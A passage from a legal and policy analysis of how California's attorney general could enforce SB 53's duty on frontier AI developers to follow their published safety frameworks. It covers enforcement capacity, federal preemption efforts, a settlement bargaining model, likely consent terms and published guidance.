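A state consent judgment is harder to cancel than an assurance, because changing a judgment normally requires a judge's approval, while an attorney general can usually release a company from an assurance by agreement. A new attorney general could stop applying a predecessor's interpretation to other developers without cancelling either.

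### How many cases would the framework duty need?

The FTC drew its settlements from the conduct of thousands of companies with similar websites and promises, but SB 53's penalties apply to very few developers. The table assumes five developers, the number that the nonprofit groups sued in November 2026, and California's pace of nine privacy settlements in about four years.

| What the cases would cover | Cases needed | Average per developer | Time at California's privacy pace |
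|---|---|---|---|
| As many complaints as Wyndham could have consulted | 5 | 1 | About 2 years |
| Three cases on each of the ten required framework topics | 30 | 6 | About 13 years |
| One case on each topic for each developer | 50 | 10 | About 22 years |
| As many complaints as the FTC had filed by 2014 | 170 | 34 | About 76 years |

Matching the FTC's total is unrealistic. It is also unnecessary, because the FTC's cases ranged from spyware to children's data. Five well-chosen complaints could do a lot to clarify the questions developers share, such as how much detail a framework needs or whether each release counts as a separate violation. If New York and Illinois each matched the pace of California's privacy enforcement and adopted the same interpretations, the three states could bring 30 cases in about four and a half years.

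Wording that only one developer uses is much harder to cover, especially since each developer must review its framework every year. At California's pace, covering every topic for every developer would take about 22 years, and most of the wording in the early cases would have changed by then.

One contested appeal could resolve a shared legal question more reliably than several settlements. Large AI developers can afford an appeal, but so could many of the companies that settled with the FTC. The agency began bringing data security cases in 2005 and had brought more than 50 by the time of the Wyndham ruling, according to *Third Circuit Green Lights FTC Data Security Authority* (2015). Before that ruling, no company had litigated the FTC's authority over unfair data security practices to a decision in the Third Circuit.

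## How discretion and bargaining would give the framework duty its content

In the earlier example, a developer promised to have outside experts test "each new model" for dangerous biological capabilities, but trained the model for three more weeks after the test. Suppose it does this for three releases in a row, and an employee tells California's attorney general. No court has interpreted a promise like this one, so its practical meaning will depend on what the attorney general's office does next.

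Attorneys general have made policy this way before. Danielle Citron, a law professor, interviewed them and their staff for *The Privacy Policymaking of State Attorneys General* (2016) and found that they had shaped companies' privacy practices through guides, letters, meetings and informal agreements as well as lawsuits. In 2012, for example, California's attorney general persuaded Apple, Google and other companies that ran app stores to let customers see an app's privacy policy before downloading it.

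### What each choice tells other developers

The office first decides whether to open an inquiry and whether to announce it. In January 2026 it sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter over sexualized images made with the company's chatbot, Grok. "Just because you stop going forward doesn't mean you get a pass," Attorney General Rob Bonta said the next month, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). Other developers could infer from this that quietly fixing a problem might not end their legal exposure. But if the office announced an inquiry into biological testing, they still wouldn't know whether a test on an early version of a model counts.

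A subpoena can reveal more, because the documents it demands show which facts the investigators care about. If the office asked for the dates of each expert test and each final training run, any competitor's lawyers who saw the request would spot the issue. The office's public statements are usually vaguer. When Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI, he said developers had "a moral and legal responsibility" to keep their models from carrying out cyberattacks, even during testing, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Developers could tell from this that their internal tests were a concern, but not which law they might be breaking.

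An attorney general's choice of law shows developers which kind of mistake is most dangerous. By suing OpenAI under the UCL and public nuisance law, Bonta made misleading safety statements look riskier than violating a framework. According to Broadband Breakfast, he also used OpenAI's own research against it, citing a report in which the company found that more capable models are harder to supervise. A cautious developer might respond by publishing less of this research, which would be a bad result for a law meant to increase transparency.

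The office first has to commit to an interpretation when it files a lawsuit. To seek an SB 53 penalty in the example, it would have to allege that "each new model" means the version the company releases. The complaint against OpenAI runs to 31 pages, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026), so other companies can compare their testing arrangements with the ones Bonta challenges. If the office settles before filing, it never has to put its interpretation in writing.

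### Money, expertise and votes

The office has limited resources for these cases. The governor's budget proposed eight permanent positions and about $2.2 million for SB 53 in 2026–27, with slightly less each year after, according to the California Assembly Budget Committee (2026). The same staff would also review whistleblower complaints and write the annual report on them. In April the committee's staff recommended leaving the request open.

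The request is about 0.3% of the $691 million that the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) lists for the California Department of Justice's legal services, but the department, which the attorney general heads, told legislators in August 2025 that it couldn't absorb the cost of enforcing the bill, according to the California Legislature. It wanted eight positions then too, although that version of the bill would also have made the attorney general review companies' incident reports. Another agency now has that job, so staff in those positions should have more time for investigations.

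The SB 53 request includes $250,000 for technical consultants. For investigations under a new social media law, the department expects to pay experts $500 to $1,000 an hour. At those rates, $250,000 buys 250 to 500 hours, or roughly six to twelve weeks of one person's full-time work. A single dispute over what three weeks of extra training did to a model could use most of that time.

SB 53 also competes with much larger cases. The department spent about $20.4 million on work related to the federal administration between July 2024 and June 2025, more than nine times the annual request for SB 53. The committee credits one lawsuit from that work with protecting $15.7 billion in transportation grants, while no SB 53 case is likely to bring in more than a few million dollars.

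Bonta is trying to build more expertise in his office through an "AI oversight, accountability and regulation program". SB 69, a bill to require such a programme, stalled in committee in August 2025, according to CalMatters' *SB 69*. The California Legislature recorded the department's estimate that it would need 28 staff and $7 million a year. New York's new AI unit will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act and also help colleagues with privacy, cybersecurity and digital scams, according to PYMNTS's *New York Creates AI Enforcement Unit as States Step Up Oversight*. Its specialists may therefore have little time to look for breaches that have caused no harm.

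Elections also give attorneys general a reason to favour visible cases. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll that month said AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. An attorney general can explain a cyberattack to those voters much more easily than a test on the wrong version of a model. In *For-Profit Public Enforcement* (2014), the law professors Margaret Lemos and Max Minzner argued that public enforcers also pursue big recoveries partly for their reputation, because outsiders can measure money more easily than deterrence. A $3 million penalty against a company as rich as OpenAI would do little for an attorney general's reputation.

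But California also has a financial reason to go easy on AI companies. The Los Angeles Times reported that the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and that the money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta sued OpenAI anyway, but the state's financial interest could matter more in a case where the public wouldn't notice if his office decided not to act.

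A new attorney general can change enforcement priorities without explaining why. In November, Democrats won attorney general offices in five more states, including Iowa. Iowa's Republican attorney general had led the 15 states that told OpenAI to preserve evidence, and her successor could pursue that case or drop it.

### Where federal efforts to displace state laws stand

Congress can preempt, or override, state law by statute, but as of December 2026 it had not done so for the framework laws. The table lists the main federal efforts.

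| Federal effort | What it does or would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, December 2025 | Directs the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and withholds some broadband funds from states with "onerous" ones | In force, but cannot cancel a state law by itself |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Asks Congress to override state laws it considers too burdensome | A request to Congress |
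| House discussion draft, June 2026 | Would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and create a federal framework duty | A draft |
| FTC policy statement, July 2026 | Would treat a state AI law as overridden where it conflicts with federal regulation | A proposal |
| FRONTIER Act | Would bar new duties on developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting | A bill that its Democratic sponsor is rewriting |

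Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes most of these efforts and the objections to them. According to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*, the Justice Department's task force plans to argue that state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, conflict with federal rules or are otherwise illegal. But the task force has to persuade a judge, and Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* (2026) notes that its creation did not change any company's obligations under state law.

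The department's first major attempt didn't produce a ruling. In April, xAI sued to block a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems, and the Justice Department joined the case, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026). Colorado replaced the law with a weaker one in May, before any judge had decided whether the original was valid.

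Congress now seems less likely to abolish the framework duty. The June draft would have replaced it with a stronger federal version, with audits every six months and penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November. Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it would preempt only weaker state laws, but her Republican co-author hasn't endorsed the changes, as Lau and colleagues note. President Trump could also veto the bill. If it became law, someone would have to decide whether SB 53, which requires no outside audits, was weaker.

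Bonta wants federal rules but doesn't want them to replace California's. In September he joined a bipartisan group of attorneys general who urged Congress to regulate large AI models. He has also opposed a Federal Communications Commission inquiry into preempting state AI laws (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*).

The uncertainty affects Bonta's choices even without a federal statute. A developer facing an SB 53 penalty could argue that the law is unconstitutional, as xAI argued about a Colorado law. xAI claimed that Colorado was compelling the company's speech and regulating conduct outside the state. Bonta would then risk losing the whole statute in a case worth a few million dollars.

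### Why both sides would probably settle

The example can be turned into a simple settlement model of a kind economists have used since the 1970s. All the figures in the model are illustrative.

A judge would decide once whether "each new model" means the released version, so either all three releases are violations or none is. Suppose the odds are even and the judge would impose the maximum of $1 million for each violation. The developer then has a 50% chance of owing $3 million, so the expected penalty is $1.5 million. Taking the case to judgment would cost the state $2 million and the developer $5 million.

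If both sides care only about money, the state expects to lose $0.5 million by litigating, because it would win $1.5 million on average and spend $2 million. The developer expects to lose $6.5 million, which is the expected penalty plus its own costs. Both would prefer any settlement between zero and $6.5 million to litigating. But the state would also do better by dropping the case than by litigating, so a developer that knew this could refuse to pay anything.

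The state can make a credible threat only if it wants something besides the penalty. Let V be the value it places on a ruling, which would guide other developers and simplify later cases. The lowest settlement it would accept is then V minus $0.5 million. Let D be the amount the developer would pay to avoid disclosing embarrassing documents or trade secrets at trial. The most it would pay is $6.5 million plus D. The state will prefer to litigate only if its minimum is higher than the developer's maximum:

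V − $0.5 million > $6.5 million + D

V > $7 million + D

The $7 million is the two sides' combined litigation costs. The expected penalty cancels out because one side expects to receive what the other expects to pay.

| Value of a ruling to the state (V) | Cost of disclosure to the developer (D) | State's minimum | Developer's maximum | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3 million | $0 | $2.5 million | $6.5 million | Settlement |
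| $10 million | $0 | $9.5 million | $6.5 million | Litigation |
| $10 million | $10 million | $9.5 million | $16.5 million | Settlement |
| $20 million | $10 million | $19.5 million | $16.5 million | Litigation |

If avoiding disclosure is worth $10 million to the developer, the state has to value a ruling at more than $17 million. That would pay for eight lawsuits like this one, and the industry has only a handful of large developers. The constitutional risk also lowers V, and could make it negative if Bonta expects to lose.

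Lawsuits often go to trial because both sides are confident of winning, but SB 53's penalty is too small for that to happen here. Suppose V and D are zero and each side is certain that it will win. The state would settle for as little as $1 million, which is the $3 million it expects to win minus its costs, and the developer would pay up to $5 million to avoid a trial. The August 2025 version of the bill allowed up to $10 million for the worst violations. At that rate the state would demand at least $28 million, more than the developer would pay, and the case would go to trial. The legislature probably made a precedent less likely when it lowered the maximum penalty.

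The model leaves out some reasons to litigate rather than settle. A developer that would face the same legal question at every release might want a ruling in its favour. An attorney general doesn't personally pay for litigation, and could insist on publishing a detailed complaint even if the case settles. The complaint would disclose some of what the developer was paying to hide, so the developer would offer less to settle.

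### What the settlement would probably say

An agreement can also give the office more than the money available under SB 53's penalty section. The table lists four likely terms for the example.

| Term | Possible content | Effect on the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Clarified clause | Outside experts will test the version the company intends to release, and further training requires a new test | Defines this developer's promise from now on, but not what the old wording meant |
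| Outside monitor | An independent expert reviews every release for three years | Lets the monitor settle new questions as they come up |
| Reporting | The company tells the attorney general within ten days if it releases a model without a completed test | Gives the office evidence that SB 53 doesn't require developers to send it |
| No admission | The company denies that it broke the law | Leaves competitors free to defend the old interpretation |

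The clarified clause would appear in the company's framework, so breaking it later would violate both SB 53 and the settlement. A company can offer such a change without admitting a breach, as OpenAI did when it clarified its wording over GPT-5.3-Codex (Nolan, 2026).

The monitor could end up with more influence over what the duty requires than the attorney general has. Suppose the company spends two days training the model to be more polite after the experts finish their test. The new clause seems to require another test, but the extra training almost certainly made the model no better at biology. The company asks the monitor, who says it can go ahead without one. Over three years the monitor might answer dozens of such questions, and the company would treat the answers as rules. Competitors would never learn about them unless the settlement required the monitor to publish a summary.

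The reporting term makes up for some of SB 53's weaknesses. The office would learn of a breach within days, well before the one-year limit for seeking a penalty could run out, but it would still learn nothing new about the other developers.

### The incentive to promise less

A developer that has just paid for breaking a specific promise can avoid paying again by making the promise vaguer. It can replace "outside experts will test each new model" with "we will consider outside testing where appropriate". SB 53 permits this if the company publishes and justifies the change. The new framework would still cover the required topic, but the company could hardly ever break it.

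Competitors have the same incentive, and they can act before anyone investigates them. Suppose a company has promised to wait for a new test, and the three-week delay would cost it $30 million in sales. It could keep the promise and lose the sales, break it and risk a penalty, or rewrite it at almost no cost. The first successful case could therefore make frameworks clearer but weaker, which would defeat much of the case's purpose.

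The thinner compliance documents that OpenAI and Anthropic have published may be an early sign of this.

A settlement can stop the company that signs it from weakening its framework. It could forbid the company to loosen the testing clause for three years, or require advance notice to the attorney general, as OpenAI's restructuring agreement does for some changes. A settlement can't bind competitors, and the best protection against them weakening their frameworks is probably a New York rule on how much detail a framework needs. California's attorney general could also argue that a framework full of phrases like "where appropriate" no longer describes the company's approach and so isn't a "compliant document". That argument would work against an empty framework, but probably not against a specific, modest one.

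### How a judge would review the deal

A judge doesn't have to approve a settlement made through an assurance. A judge can refuse to sign a consent judgment, but rarely has much reason to. In *California State Automobile Association Inter-Insurance Bureau v. Superior Court* (1990), the California Supreme Court said that a judge may reject an agreed judgment that is contrary to public policy or incorporates an erroneous rule of law. The judge could therefore, in theory, ask whether the clarified clause misstates what SB 53 requires, but both parties want approval, so neither would argue that it does.

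Appeals courts have resisted judges who demanded more. In 2011 federal judge Jed Rakoff refused to approve a $285 million settlement between the Securities and Exchange Commission and Citigroup, partly because the bank hadn't admitted anything and he had no proven facts to judge the deal by. The federal appeals court in New York overturned his decision in 2014. It held that a judge should check that such a settlement is fair and reasonable and doesn't harm the public interest, but can't insist on finding out whether the allegations are true. The ruling doesn't bind California's courts, but it shows why a judge who approves a settlement usually adds little to the law.

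Federal antitrust law offers a better procedure. Under the Tunney Act of 1974, the Justice Department must publish a proposed consent judgment, explain it, and give the public 60 days to comment before a judge decides whether it serves the public interest. If SB 53 had a similar requirement, a competitor could object that an early test is good enough, or a watchdog that the new clause is too weak, and the attorney general would have to answer both. The judge still wouldn't decide whether the developer had broken its old promise, but other companies would get a much clearer account of the attorney general's reasoning.

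The terms can change after the judge signs them. Under section 533 of California's Code of Civil Procedure, a court may modify or end an injunction when the facts or the law have materially changed, or when doing so would serve "the ends of justice." For example, a test that experts considered essential in 2027 might be useless for a model released in 2028, and the parties would probably agree on a replacement and ask the judge to approve it. A developer could also ask to end the judgment if Congress preempted SB 53. Competitors that had copied the original terms would have to notice the change and guess the reason for it.

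### What the office could publish

The attorney general could explain the framework duty without suing anyone, by publishing guidance on common problems such as how much further training makes a new test necessary. But California law limits how far that guidance can go without formal rule-making power. In *Tidewater Marine Western v. Bradshaw* (1996), the California Supreme Court refused to defer to a labour agency's written enforcement policy because the policy was a regulation and the agency had skipped the required public procedure. A developer could probably make the same objection to general guidance under SB 53. The court also said that advice about a specific case isn't a regulation, so the office's explanations of individual decisions would be easier to defend.

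Closing letters would do that. The FTC's staff publishes some of the letters it sends when it ends an investigation, and these can explain why it decided not to act. In the example, the office might write that it closed the matter because the extra training used no biological data, and that it would expect a new test if a company added such data after the experts had finished. Other developers could apply that reasoning immediately. The letter could leave out the company's name and trade secrets. But there are so few large developers that many readers would guess whose model it was.

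Such a letter wouldn't bind a judge, and a careful office would probably say in it that closing the case doesn't mean the company complied. Developers might also treat the facts in the letter as a safe harbour and do no more than match them. Even so, it would avoid the kind of uncertainty the office left by staying silent about GPT-5.3-Codex.

State legislators can also ask the attorney general for a formal opinion on a question of law, such as whether violations of SB 53 accumulate by release or by day. They could do this without accusing any company. The office publishes its opinions, and courts give them some weight.

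When the office settles, it could file a detailed complaint along with the consent judgment. By then it has already investigated the facts and chosen an interpretation, so writing them down would take little work compared with a trial. A developer would try to negotiate the details out of the complaint, probably by offering a larger penalty. If the office wants other companies to know what the duty requires, it should usually accept the smaller penalty and publish the details.
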